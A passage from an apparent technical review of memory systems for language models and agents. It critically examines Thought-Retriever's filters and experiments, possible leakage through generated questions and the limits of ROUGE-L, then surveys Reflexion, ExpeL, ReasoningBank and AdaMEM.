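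Existing trees are also less rigid than the example suggests. MemWalker's summaries mainly guide the model to a raw segment, and the model can turn back if it has chosen badly. In Chen and colleagues' example, a story about a young Martian called Ro, the model opened one segment, couldn't answer the question from it, went back up and found the relevant line in another. A bad grouping may therefore add a few steps without hiding the evidence. MemWalker would still struggle with the four-chunk question, because the model answers from one raw segment plus whatever it has kept from the parts of the tree it has visited.

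The objection applies even less to RAPTOR. Its groups can overlap, so K2 could appear in one summary with K1 and in another with K3. In Sarthi and colleagues' main tests, the program filled 2,000 tokens with about 20 items from any level of the tree. In a test on a single story, the model answered 57.9% of the questions correctly with raw chunks alone and 73.7% when the program searched all three levels. Feng and colleagues compared Thought-Retriever with MemWalker but not with RAPTOR, so their results don't show whether thoughts work better than RAPTOR's more flexible tree.

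Old thoughts, too, are fixed before a new question arrives. They reflect what people asked before, and they help only if some earlier question needed the same chunks together. Feng and colleagues assume that users' questions are varied enough for this to happen often. That seems reasonable for a research group that keeps returning to the same papers, but less so for a public service where each visitor brings a new topic. A tree covers the whole document from the start, whereas Thought-Retriever stores no thoughts about a chapter that nobody has asked about, although the chapter's raw chunks remain searchable.

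The tree covers every page, but the model must therefore summarise pages that nobody will ever need. Thoughts come from answers that the model had to write anyway. This is probably the better argument for thoughts, since it holds even if they group the chunks no better than a tree would.

### What the two checks let through

Feng and colleagues describe a mark of 0 as meaning that a thought is "meaningless or hallucinated". But the prompt they print only has the model decide whether the answer is an actual answer or a statement that the question can't be answered. If someone asks when a bridge opened and the model answers 1932 although the retrieved chunk gives 1923, the answer still gets a 1 because it is an actual answer.

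The model has little basis for checking the answer in this step because the second call doesn't include the retrieved chunks. It might notice an error about something it knows from training, but not one about a recent paper or a company's internal documents. The model also marks the answer before writing the thought, so the mark doesn't cover anything the thought adds. In the GLUE example, a modest and accurate answer would deserve its 1, and that mark would also let the thought's additions into the memory.

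Feng and colleagues asked ten volunteers to assess the thoughts, with five independently rating each one. They report that the system's judgments matched the volunteers' 96% of the time on one set of thoughts and 93% on another. They conclude that the mark reliably filters hallucinated content.

The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. Under the printed instructions, volunteers gave each thought 0, 1 or 2 points for usefulness, relevance and correctness. The instructions mention a question and several thoughts, but not the source text. A volunteer could recognise an irrelevant or plainly wrong thought, but the thought about GLUE would probably have received full marks. The paper also doesn't report how the researchers compared a three-point score with a yes-or-no mark, or how many of the thoughts were bad. If 95 out of 100 were good, a filter that approved everything would agree with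 the volunteers 95% of the time.

The similarity check has a different weakness, which is that it can reject a correction as a duplicate. For example, a company might add its staff handbook to the collection. An employee asks about holidays, and the system stores the thought that full-time staff get 20 days of paid leave a year. The next year, the company raises the allowance to 25 days and adds the new handbook. When another employee asks, the program retrieves the new page and the model answers correctly. But the candidate thought differs from the old one by a single number, like the near-duplicates in *Facts as First Class Objects*. If the two thoughts have a similarity of 0.85 or more, as seems likely, the program will discard the correct figure and keep the old one.

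The published algorithm only adds thoughts to memory and has no step for changing or deleting them. The old holiday allowance would therefore stay there and compete with the new handbook page whenever someone asked about leave. Root sources would make this fairly easy to repair. When the company withdrew the old handbook, a program could look up every thought derived from it and delete those thoughts or have the model rewrite them. Feng and colleagues propose root sources as a way to verify thoughts, but the algorithm doesn't use them for such repairs.

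Errors can also spread from one thought to the next. If the program retrieves the old allowance for a question about how leave compares across departments, the model may base its answer on that outdated figure. The resulting thought repeats the mistake, and the similarity check is unlikely to stop it because it concerns a different topic. The new thought also has more root sources than the first, so it may look better supported. Other systems rewrite or delete such entries, but in Thought-Retriever someone would have to find and remove them by hand.

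## Thought-Retriever: what the experiments found

In each of the main tests of Thought-Retriever, a model writes one text about a set of documents, and Feng and colleagues compare it with a reference text. They built three of the five tasks from academic papers and called them AcademicEval. The other two come from public datasets of government reports (GovReport) and news articles (WCEP). None of the five involves a conversation or a returning user.

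| Task | What the model writes | Reference text | Average length of the documents | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract-single | An abstract for one paper | The paper's own abstract | 8,295 | 100 |
| Abstract-multi | One abstract for five papers | GPT-4o's summary of the five abstracts | 33,637 | 30 |
| Related-multi | A paper's "related work" section | The original section | 22,107 | 30 |
| GovReport | A summary of one report | The dataset's summary | 8,910 | 100 |
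| WCEP | A summary of several articles on one event | The dataset's summary | 8,176 | 30 |

For the two abstract tasks, the researchers cut the abstract and conclusion out of each paper. In Related-multi, each chunk is the abstract of another paper, either one that the target paper cites or a random one from the same broad field. The cited papers far outnumber the eight items that the program can retrieve, so this task is the closest to the motivating example, which has four chunks and room for two.

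The experiments used Mixtral 8x7B, a model from late 2023, with a context window of 4,096 tokens, of which at most 2,000 could be retrieved text. Mixtral can handle a larger window. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran it with 32,000 tokens in *AcademicEval*, a larger benchmark with the same name as Thought-Retriever's and some of the same authors.

The main comparison has twelve baselines. Two search by keywords (BM25 and TF-IDF) and four by embeddings (Contriever, DPR, DRAGON and Qwen3-Embed-8b). IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning, and RECOMP condenses the retrieved text before passing it to the model. Two skip retrieval and give Mixtral the first or last 4,096 tokens of the documents. The last two are other models with larger context windows, OpenOrca-8k and Nous Hermes-32k.

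### How the answers were scored

The researchers scored each text with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the answer has m and the reference has n, then:

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

The F1 score measures shared wording, although Feng and colleagues describe it as measuring semantic similarity. Suppose the reference is "Leaderboards reward accuracy and ignore the cost of running a model", which has 11 words. The answer "Leaderboards reward accurate models but ignore cost" means roughly the same thing, but only four of its seven words match the reference in order, so its F1 is 8/18, or 0.44. The answer "Leaderboards ignore accuracy and reward the cost of running a model" means the opposite, yet it scores 18/22, or 0.82, because nine of its 11 words match in order.

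For the second measure, a judge model, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, receives the reference and two answers, one of them from Thought-Retriever, and picks the one closer to the reference. A baseline's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the baseline's answer, so a rate below 50% favours Thought-Retriever. Unlike ROUGE-L, a judge model can recognise a paraphrase or a reversed meaning. But both measures reward resemblance to the reference, so anything that helps a system reproduce the reference will raise its score on both.

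### Questions written from the abstracts

The tests had no users whose questions could fill the thought memory, so the researchers generated questions in two ways. One was to fill in templates, such as "What are the practical applications of the research in '{title}'?" Some templates also quote a sentence. The other was to give language models a paper's title and abstract and ask for 20 questions.

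So the models that wrote these questions were given the abstracts. In Abstract-single, the abstract is the reference answer, and in Abstract-multi, the reference is a summary of five abstracts. The wording of an abstract could have reached the memory through the questions. For instance, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's abstract recommends that leaderboards report "model size, energy efficiency, and inference latency". A model given this abstract might well generate a question about why leaderboards should report energy efficiency and inference latency. Thought-Retriever writes each thought from both the question and the answer, so these terms could end up in a thought and then in the abstract that Mixtral writes. The baselines could get them only from the body of the paper.

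The published outputs don't settle whether this happened. Thought-Retriever's abstract for this paper lists energy efficiency, model size and inference latency, but so does the abstract written with DPR, which doesn't use thoughts. The Thought-Retriever paper also doesn't specify which questions the researchers used for which task. The printed prompt asks for questions that would help in writing a related-work section, so perhaps they used it only for Related-multi. That would do little harm, because every method in that task receives the target paper's abstract in its query. But Feng and colleagues present both ways of writing questions as general. If they used the second for the abstract tasks, the scores on those tasks partly measure how much of the answer had leaked into the memory. Repeating the tests with questions written only from the body of each paper would be a simple way to find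 out.

The abstract tasks may favour thoughts for another reason. Every method searches with the same query for every paper, which asks for an abstract covering the main theme, findings and conclusions. The query doesn't mention the paper's subject, so an embedding model has little basis for ranking raw chunks. Thoughts already read like short summaries, so they may match the query better. The baselines might have done better if the query had included the paper's title.

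### The main results

Each cell below gives the F1 score and, in brackets, the win rate against Thought-Retriever. The last row is the plain average over the five tasks. In the "oracle" condition, the researchers picked the raw chunks that shared the most wording with the reference answer.

| | Contriever | Nous Hermes-32k | Qwen3-Embed-8b | MemWalker | Oracle | Thought-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
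| Abstract-single | 0.242 (13%) | 0.247 (30%) | 0.245 (28%) | 0.268 (40%) | 0.278 (46%) | 0.290 |
| Abstract-multi | 0.232 (15%) | 0.204 (7%) | 0.240 (20%) | 0.255 (35%) | 0.255 (42%) | 0.275 |
| Related-multi | 0.201 (35%) | 0.183 (15%) | 0.211 (35%) | 0.212 (44%) | 0.214 (49%) | 0.216 |
| GovReport | 0.223 (40%) | 0.238 (37%) | 0.229 (42%) | 0.229 (45%) | 0.255 (62%) | 0.232 |
| WCEP | 0.211 (40%) | 0.214 (37%) | 0.235 (44%) | 0.228 (39%) | 0.245 (55%) | 0.238 |
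| Average | 0.222 (29%) | 0.217 (25%) | 0.232 (34%) | 0.238 (41%) | 0.249 (51%) | 0.250 |

The paper's abstract reports average gains of "at least 7.6%" in F1 and 16% in win rate. Both figures come from the comparison with Qwen3-Embed-8b, the best of the twelve baselines on average. Thought-Retriever's F1 was higher by 18.4%, 14.6%, 2.4%, 1.3% and 1.3% on the five tasks, a mean gain of 7.6%. Comparing the average F1 scores, 0.250 and 0.232, gives nearly the same result. The win-rate gain is in percentage points. Qwen3-Embed-8b's average win rate was 33.8%, about 16 points below 50%, which means the judge preferred Thought-Retriever about two times out of three.

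"At least" is wrong, though, because an appendix reports a stronger baseline, the summary tree MemWalker. Against it, Thought-Retriever's average gain in F1 is 4.7%, and the win rate differs from 50% by about 9 points. Even these figures may overstate Thought-Retriever's advantage, because the researchers' tree had room for only 27 segments, or about 13,500 tokens. That is enough for a single paper but only about 40% of the text in an average Abstract-multi case. MemWalker's more serious handicap is its speed, as it took between 25 and 85 seconds per question, compared with less than four for Thought-Retriever.

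Most of Thought-Retriever's advantage comes from the two abstract tasks, where the questions may have leaked the answers. On the other three, it beat Qwen3-Embed-8b by 0.003 to 0.005, and the paper reports no margins of error. If each case counts as one comparison, a win rate of 35% in 30 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 53%, so the Related-multi result is compatible with a tie. The GovReport and WCEP results are too, but on both abstract tasks the judge's preference is too strong to be chance. Some of the printed rates don't quite fit this assumption, since no whole number of wins out of 30 gives 44%, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted.

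On GovReport, three baselines that read long stretches of text had a higher F1 than Thought-Retriever's 0.232. Mixtral with the first 4,096 tokens of the report scored 0.234, Nous Hermes-32k 0.238 and OpenOrca-8k 0.244. But the judge preferred Thought-Retriever to each of them, and their win rates against it were 45%, 37% and 41%. Feng and colleagues suggest that long-context models may have seen the public datasets in training. That can't explain why the Mixtral baseline scored higher, because Thought-Retriever used the same Mixtral model. Government reports may put their main points near the beginning, which would help a baseline that reads only the first 4,096 tokens.

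The same baseline did strangely badly on academic papers. With the first 4,096 tokens of a paper, Mixtral scored only 0.118 on Abstract-single. In another of the researchers' experiments, a model that saw only the title scored 0.19, and Zhang and colleagues got about the same from two other models. A model given half a paper should not do worse than one given only its title. Feng and colleagues blame the tables and symbols in academic text, but Mixtral scored 0.241 with the whole text of different papers in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The baseline may have been set up badly, perhaps with text filling the whole window and leaving no room for an answer. Whatever the cause, the low score is poor evidence that models can't write abstracts from full papers.

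### Better than the right chunks?

Thought-Retriever had a higher F1 than the oracle on all three AcademicEval tasks, even though the researchers knew the answer when they chose the oracle's chunks. Feng and colleagues think this is because raw chunks contain a lot of padding, so thoughts can fit more of the relevant material into 2,000 tokens. This is plausible, and it is the system's intended effect. But leaked wording would produce the same pattern, with the largest margins over the oracle on the two abstract tasks, where the questions could have revealed something about the answer. The oracle is also not the upper limit that the paper calls it, because it picks chunks one at a time and four of them may repeat the same point.

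On GovReport and WCEP, the oracle did best on both measures. Good raw passages were therefore more useful than thoughts on these tasks, and a better retriever could in principle have found them.

The researchers also measured coverage with the precision and recall over root sources described earlier, counting the oracle's chunks as the ones each question needed. On Related-multi, Thought-Retriever's recall was 0.82, against 0.52 for MemWalker, but the ROUGE-L F1 of the sections the model wrote rose only from 0.212 to 0.216. On GovReport, recall rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and F1 from 0.229 to 0.232. If a thought contained everything in its root sources, such large gains in coverage should have improved the texts more. Either the thoughts had lost much of what they covered, or ROUGE-L is too coarse to detect the improvement.

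Some evidence supports the second explanation. To test whether bad thoughts do damage, the researchers added irrelevant ones on Related-multi and, according to one of their two descriptions, also withheld the abstracts of the cited papers. F1 was 0.207, compared with 0.208 for raw chunks alone. If the abstracts were withheld, the model scored 0.207 without any of the papers it was supposed to discuss, so retrieval can have contributed very little to the complete system's 0.216.

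### Does the system improve as thoughts accumulate?

Feng and colleagues varied the number of stored thoughts from 0 to about 45 on Abstract-multi and Related-multi. F1 tended to rise with the number of thoughts, within a range of roughly 0.20 to 0.28. They call this "a new type of scaling law". In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula, fitted over several orders of magnitude, that predicts a model's error from its size or amount of training data. Feng and colleagues give no formula, and their largest memory held fewer thoughts than a busy user might produce in a week. Their results can't show whether the benefit levels off at 500 thoughts, or whether old and mistaken thoughts crowd out the rest at 50,000.

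The curve could also rise simply because the later thoughts were about the papers in the test. A better experiment in the appendix addresses this. The researchers split each dataset in half, filled the memory from the first half, and tested on the second, once with that memory and once starting from an empty one.

| F1 on the second half | Empty memory | Filled memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract-multi | 0.235 | 0.250 | 6.4% |
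| Related-multi | 0.198 | 0.210 | 6.1% |

This is the most direct evidence that old thoughts help with new cases, because only the memory differs. It rests on about 15 cases per task, again without margins of error. The gain on Abstract-multi, 0.015, is much smaller than the 0.043 by which Thought-Retriever beat Contriever in the main test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of cases, but it suggests that much of the advantage in the main test came from earlier questions about the same papers that the model then had to summarise. That advantage would still be useful to a research group that returns to the same papers every week. A thought about one paper may help with another just by supplying the vocabulary of the field, so the result doesn't establish the "transferable reasoning patterns" that the researchers infer from it.

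### Abstract questions and deeper thoughts

The researchers tested whether more abstract questions retrieve more abstract thoughts. They used a language model to help rank six questions by abstraction. The most concrete asked how many benchmarks a paper used, and the most abstract asked about the future implications of "user-centric utility" in evaluating NLP models. They then averaged the abstraction levels of the items retrieved for each question, counting each raw chunk as level 1. The average rose from around 1.2 to around 1.7 as the questions became more abstract.

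With eight items, two level-2 thoughts and six raw chunks have an average level of 1.25, while five level-2 thoughts and three chunks average about 1.63. So the result could arise simply because abstract questions retrieved more thoughts and fewer raw chunks, even if no thought was built on other thoughts. That is still encouraging, because the system has no other way to choose between thoughts and chunks. But six questions can only illustrate the idea, and they seem to concern different papers, which may also have differed in the number and kind of thoughts stored about them.

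### Filters, retrievers and models

Removing the filters lowered performance on both datasets. The researchers removed the yes-or-no mark and the similarity check together, so the drop can't be traced to either one. The test with irrelevant thoughts doesn't separate their effects either, because a thought about an unrelated subject will rarely be similar enough to a question for the program to retrieve it. No test included thoughts that were on the right subject but made a wrong claim, which are more dangerous than irrelevant ones.

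Thought-Retriever kept its advantage when the embedding model or the language model was changed. On Abstract-single, it raised F1 from 0.242 to 0.290 with Contriever and from 0.268 to 0.326 with NV-Embed, an embedding model about 70 times as large. Gains of about 20% in both cases suggest that thoughts and better embeddings help separately. The default system's lead on this task shrinks from 18% to 8% when the baseline is NV-Embed alone. Thought-Retriever scored 0.285 and Contriever 0.238 with Llama-3-70B in place of Mixtral, and 0.259 and 0.231 with the much smaller Qwen-7B. All of these comparisons use Abstract-single, though, so any leak through the questions would affect every one of them.

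One experiment tested whether the system could use thoughts from other models. It had to write a paper's abstract from the title, with help from text by models playing roles, such as GPT-4 as a doctor and GPT-3.5 as a programmer. Over 30 papers, the ROUGE-L F1 score was 0.19 from the title alone, 0.22 with the other models' raw text, 0.24 with thoughts made from that text, and 0.25 with the actual paper. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can learn quickly from others. But a model playing a doctor can't know what a paper found unless it saw the paper in training. The 0.01 gap between using thoughts and using the actual paper is therefore weak evidence of learning, because ROUGE-L gives most of the available score to fluent text on the right subject.

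Two other tests do not use ROUGE-L. On LooGLE, a benchmark of questions about long documents, Thought-Retriever answered 27% of the factual questions and 57% of the reasoning questions correctly, while Contriever scored 20% and 50%. These percentages are consistent with 30 questions of each kind, in which case Thought-Retriever would have answered two more of each kind correctly.

The other test is the only one with real users. Arxiv Copilot, the demonstration system, showed people two answers, one based only on raw chunks and one based on chunks and thoughts. About 75% of 500 users preferred the answer that drew on thoughts. With that many users, there is little doubt about the preference unless the order of the answers influenced them, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling the order. This test is also the best evidence that people like answers based on thoughts when they ask their own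 questions. However, users can't easily judge whether an answer about unfamiliar papers is accurate, and they might prefer a confident overview, like the thought about GLUE, to a careful one.

### Larger context windows

Feng and colleagues designed the system in 2024, when small context windows were a more common constraint. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). All the documents in an average Abstract-multi case would fill about 3% of it. A current model could read everything in any of the five tasks, but no published test compares Thought-Retriever with a model that does so.

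Reading all the documents costs more than retrieving from them. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, the documents for one Abstract-multi case cost about 34 cents to read, while 2,000 retrieved tokens cost 2 cents. Surcharges for long inputs can widen the gap. When Anthropic dropped its surcharge for two models in March 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google still charged more per token above a certain length.

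Reading the full history costs more, but in three 2026 tests of conversational memory it usually did at least as well as a memory system. In *ZenBrain* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 52.2% of 500 questions correctly when it read the full history and 47.7% when it read five retrieved memories, which used less than a hundredth of the tokens. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), which used a newer model, the best memory system scored 0.656 on LongMemEval, against 0.666 for the full history. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that the full history matched or beat the best memory system below about 150 conversations. After nine weeks of simulated use, the winner depended on which model judged the answers, and the memory system read about half as many tokens. None of these systems is Thought-Retriever, and recalling a conversation is a different task from summarising papers.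 But the results suggest that when a collection fits in the context window, the main reason to use stored entries is now their lower cost.

Larger collections still need retrieval. At 200 tokens each, the 100,000 abstracts in Arxiv Copilot would total about 20 million tokens, far more than any of these context windows can hold. Thoughts might be more useful there than in the published tests, where the longest cases averaged about 34,000 tokens. However, the only results at that scale are the users' preferences.

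The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, but no one seems to have independently replicated its results, and no later study appears to have used Thought-Retriever as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues didn't include it in their larger benchmark, although three of them had helped to develop it. That benchmark would have been a good test because its abstract task alone has roughly 460 test papers, compared with Feng and colleagues' 100.

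## ExpeL and ReasoningBank: lessons from past tasks

The thoughts in Thought-Retriever summarize sets of documents. Other systems build experiential memory by writing advice based on an agent's trajectories. Such advice is harder to get right than a summary because it has to explain why the agent's actions worked or failed, while a trajectory shows only what the agent did and perhaps whether it worked.

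### Two systems from 2023

Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of an agent that learns from failed attempts. After each attempt, a simple rule, a set of tests or a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it failed, a model reads the trajectory and writes a reflection on what went wrong. The agent then retries the same task with the latest one to three reflections in its context window.

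In one of the paper's examples, set in the text-based household simulation ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found a mug and a lamp on desk 1, picked up the mug, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp there, but desk 2 had none. It reflected that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. So the advice about the order was unnecessary, and the agent was helped by knowing where the lamp stood, which is of no use in any other room.

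The Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflections did not clearly improve results over four rounds. Reflections also depended on reliable feedback about whether an attempt had succeeded. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it, but only 52% when it reflected without tests to show whether its program worked.

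Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, tried to carry lessons over from one task to another. Their agent first practises on a set of training tasks, retrying with Reflexion when it fails, and the program keeps all the trajectories. GPT-4 then reads them in two ways. It compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, which can show where the failed one went wrong, and it looks for habits that successes on different tasks have in common. Each time, it also sees the current list of insights and can make up to four changes:

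- ADD puts a new insight on the list with an importance count of 2.
- EDIT rewrites an insight and raises its count by 1.
- UPVOTE raises the count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE lowers it by 1, and the program deletes an insight whose count reaches 0.

Suppose GPT-4 adds the rule "Look for food in the fridge first." It might upvote the rule after reading a trajectory in which the agent finds a tomato there, raising the rule's count to 3. Removing the rule would then take three downvotes, perhaps from trajectories with bread and apples on the counter. The count shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the rule when it read a trajectory, not whether agents that follow the rule succeed more often.

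After practice, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its input contains the whole list of insights and the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks. Zhao and colleagues also tested the insights and the trajectories separately, with GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing the actions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Tasks completed | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
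|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28% | 40% |
| Insights only | 36% | 50% |
| Similar successes only | 31% | 55% |
| Both | 39% | 59% |

Insights helped more than whole trajectories with the questions, but less with the housework. This is probably because an agent can often copy a sequence of household actions almost step by step, while each question needs its own search. One insight was to consider an item's "nature and its typical usage" when searching for it, and the agent then looked for a pan on the stove instead of in the drawers.

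Reflexion needed three retries to reach 40% and 54% on the same two benchmarks. Its ALFWorld figure is far below 130 out of 134 because this test used a different model and fewer rounds. Adding Reflexion's reflections to the material GPT-4 drew its insights from lowered the HotpotQA result from 39% to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the reflections contained hallucinations.

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. They used models that are long out of date, and both needed tasks that an agent could restart after failing. ExpeL also stopped learning once practice ended.

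### How ReasoningBank forms and retrieves entries

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate practice stage. Its agent receives tasks one after another, gets one attempt at each, and never finds out the correct answers. The agent's memory starts empty and grows as it works. *ReasoningBank* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

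Each entry has a title that names the strategy, a one-sentence description, and the content, which gives the advice itself in a few sentences. For each task, the program goes through five steps:

1. It embeds the new task and finds the most similar earlier task.
2. It takes the entries from that earlier task and puts their titles and contents into the agent's instructions. At each step of its work, the agent has to discuss whether to use each entry before it acts.
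3. When the agent has finished, a judge model reads the task, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the reply. It then marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The judge is the same language model that runs the agent.
4. The model writes up to three new entries. After a success, the prompt asks why the approach worked. After a failure, it asks for the cause and a way to prevent it. Entries mustn't be tied to a particular website or request.
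5. The program adds the entries to the memory, together with the task and the trajectory.

ReasoningBank first compares the new task with past tasks, so the text of an entry doesn't affect whether the program retrieves it. The program can miss a useful lesson because it came from a task that looked different. Thought-Retriever instead compares the question with the thoughts themselves.

The program only adds entries and never merges, corrects or deletes them. Ouyang and colleagues kept this part simple on purpose, so that any improvement would come from what the entries contain. They describe one strategy as evolving from following navigation links, to double-checking and filtering, to cross-referencing the results with the task. The early versions must still be in the memory alongside the later ones, since nothing is deleted. Other systems keep their lessons in a single playbook and edit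 it.

### From one order history to the next

One of the paper's examples is about a shopper's order history. The earlier task and the entry below are invented to show how such a lesson could arise.

A shopper asks the agent how many orders she placed last year. The agent opens her account page, counts the five rows under "Recent Orders" and replies that there were five. The judge's instructions warn about this kind of shortcut. Their example is an agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without first sorting them by the number of searches. The judge therefore marks the attempt as a failure, because the agent never opened the full order history. The model then writes:

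> Title: Make sure the list is complete
>
> Description: A summary table may show only the latest records.
>
> Content: Before counting records or looking for the earliest one, open the full history and go through every page.

In an example from the ReasoningBank paper, a user asked for the date of their first purchase on a site. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest purchase. With ReasoningBank, it used hints from earlier tasks, went through the full purchase history and found the earliest order.

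The entry contains no dates and nothing about the shopper, so it can help with anyone's account. It would also help with a list of invoices or support tickets, if the program retrieved it.

The lesson depends heavily on the judge's verdict. If the judge had accepted "five" as a success, the model would have been prompted to explain why the approach worked. It might then have recommended the recent-orders table as a quick way to answer questions about purchases, and the later agent, following that memory, would have made the same mistake.

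Entries can also save steps on tasks the agent would have completed anyway. In another example, a user wanted the best-rated, least expensive men's shoes with at least five reviews. Without memory, the agent took 29 steps because it struggled to find the right category. With a stored hint about filtering by category, it took 10 steps.

### Results on websites and code

The main test was WebArena, a set of working websites including a shop, the shop's administration pages, a code-hosting site and a forum. Ouyang and colleagues used 684 of its tasks to compare ReasoningBank with two systems that learn only from successes: Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns them into reusable routines. All three retrieved entries the same way and simply added new ones to memory, so the comparison mainly tests the form of the entries. Each cell gives the share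 of tasks completed and, in brackets, the average number of steps.

| | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% (9.7) | 42.1% (9.2) | 44.1% (9.0) | 48.8% (8.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% (8.8) | 47.7% (8.5) | 47.6% (8.7) | 53.9% (7.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% (8.0) | 42.6% (7.9) | 40.8% (8.9) | 46.3% (7.3) |

ReasoningBank did best with every model. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. If the runs count as independent samples, the gains over no memory are too large to be chance with the two Gemini models, but the 4.6-point gain with Claude is borderline.

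Ouyang and colleagues also highlight the tasks that span several websites, where ReasoningBank beat the best baseline by an average of 4.6 points. There were only 29 such tasks, so the gain is one or two more tasks solved per model.

An agent can also take fewer steps by giving up early, so the researchers counted steps separately for successes and failures. On the shopping tasks, successful attempts fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7 and failed ones from 8.7 to 7.3, so the agent saved more steps when it succeeded. The comparison is rough because the agent with memory succeeded on a different set of tasks. Shorter attempts also offset some of the extra tokens that memory required. Including the judge and the writing of entries, ReasoningBank used only 4.3% more tokens per task than an agent without memory.

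ReasoningBank also raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Mind2Web, which tests agents one action at a time on many websites, Flash with ReasoningBank got 36.6% of steps right on unfamiliar kinds of website, up from 31.9%. It completed only 1.6% of whole tasks there, up from 1.0%.

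The system's developers produced all of these results, using models from early 2025. In an independent test, *Memory Tax* (2026) found that ReasoningBank did worse than naive RAG on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

### What failures add

To test how much the agent learned from its failures, the researchers ran ReasoningBank on the 187 shopping tasks with lessons from successes only. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of the tasks (73) without memory, 46.5% (87) with lessons from successes, and 49.7% (93) with lessons from both successes and failures. Most of the improvement came from successes. Adding lessons from failures raised the total by six tasks, which could easily be chance.

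The other two systems gained little or nothing from failures. Adding failed attempts raised Synapse from 40.6% to 41.7% and lowered AWM from 44.4% to 42.2%. This is likely because an agent can copy the mistakes in a failed trajectory stored whole or as a routine, while a written lesson can describe what to avoid.

The agent completed fewer shopping tasks when it was given entries from more earlier tasks. Its success rate was 49.7% with entries from one task, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. The second most similar task may have had little to do with the new one.

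All the lessons depend on the judge's verdicts, which were right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, compared with about 50% for guessing. To test how much the judge's errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues started with the true outcome labels and flipped a share of them at random. The agent did about equally well when between 70% and 90% of the labels were correct, and best when all of them were. The researchers conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to errors by the judge.

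Random errors do less harm than the errors a real judge makes, though. A judge that mistakenly accepts a confident reply about recent orders will probably accept the next one too, and the resulting entries will support one another. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that over half of ReasoningBank's "success" entries on shopping tasks came from failed attempts.

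### Comparing several attempts at one task

A single trajectory can't show which of its steps led to the result. If an agent logs in, sorts a table, opens the full history and gets the right date, the model has to guess which of these actions to recommend. Ouyang and colleagues therefore developed a variant called memory-aware test-time scaling (MaTTS), which uses more computation on each task.

In the parallel version, the agent attempts the same task several times. The model then reads all the trajectories together, looks for what the successful ones have in common and where the others went wrong, and writes up to five entries. If three attempts opened the full history and agreed on a date, and two stopped at the recent orders and gave a later one, it is fairly clear that the two went wrong by not opening the full history. ExpeL also compared failures with successes, but there the program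 had the actual result of each attempt. In the sequential version, the agent makes one attempt and rechecks it several times, and the model also uses the notes from those checks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 55.1% of the shopping tasks when it made five attempts at each and a model chose the best one, compared with 49.7% for ordinary ReasoningBank. The sequential version reached 54.5%. Without memory, choosing the best of five attempts gave 42.2%.

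Part of this gain comes from having five chances. Two other results help isolate the benefit of comparing attempts. When the model wrote entries from each of the five trajectories separately, the agent completed 52.4%, or five tasks fewer than with the comparison. When the researchers scored one attempt at random instead of the best of five, the agent still completed 53.0%, so the entries had probably improved. On all 684 WebArena tasks, the same measure rose from 48.8% to 51.8% with Flash, and by similar amounts with the other two models.

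At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 62.1% of the shopping tasks, so the model often failed to pick a correct attempt when there was one. The larger obstacle is that five attempts cost roughly five times as much as one, and many tasks, such as buying a pair of shoes, can be done only once.

### AdaMEM: advice for the current state

ReasoningBank retrieves its entries before the agent's first action, when only the task is known. Thirty steps later, the agent may be stuck on a problem nobody could have foreseen, with the same advice still in its instructions. *ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes its advice during the task instead.

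AdaMEM stores only successful trajectories, in raw form. The program indexes each step by the situation the agent was in, and stores the action the agent took and everything that followed. When the agent requests help with a new task, the program looks for past steps in similar situations. The model then reads what happened after those steps and writes one to three pieces of advice for the current situation.

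This strategy is temporary. In AdaMEM-Low, the mode that uses less compute, the agent keeps the strategy until it decides it no longer fits. In AdaMEM-High, the agent discards the strategy after one action and must request another whenever it needs more guidance. Neither mode stores conclusions in long-term memory, where they could go out of date, although the stored trajectories still can.

One ALFWorld task was to put two bars of soap in the bin. The first strategy was to search the cabinets, and the agent opened all four without finding any soap. It decided the strategy was outdated and requested a new one, which was to go to the countertop. There it picked up one bar and tried to take the second, but the simulation didn't allow this. The third strategy was to throw away the first bar and then come back for the other.

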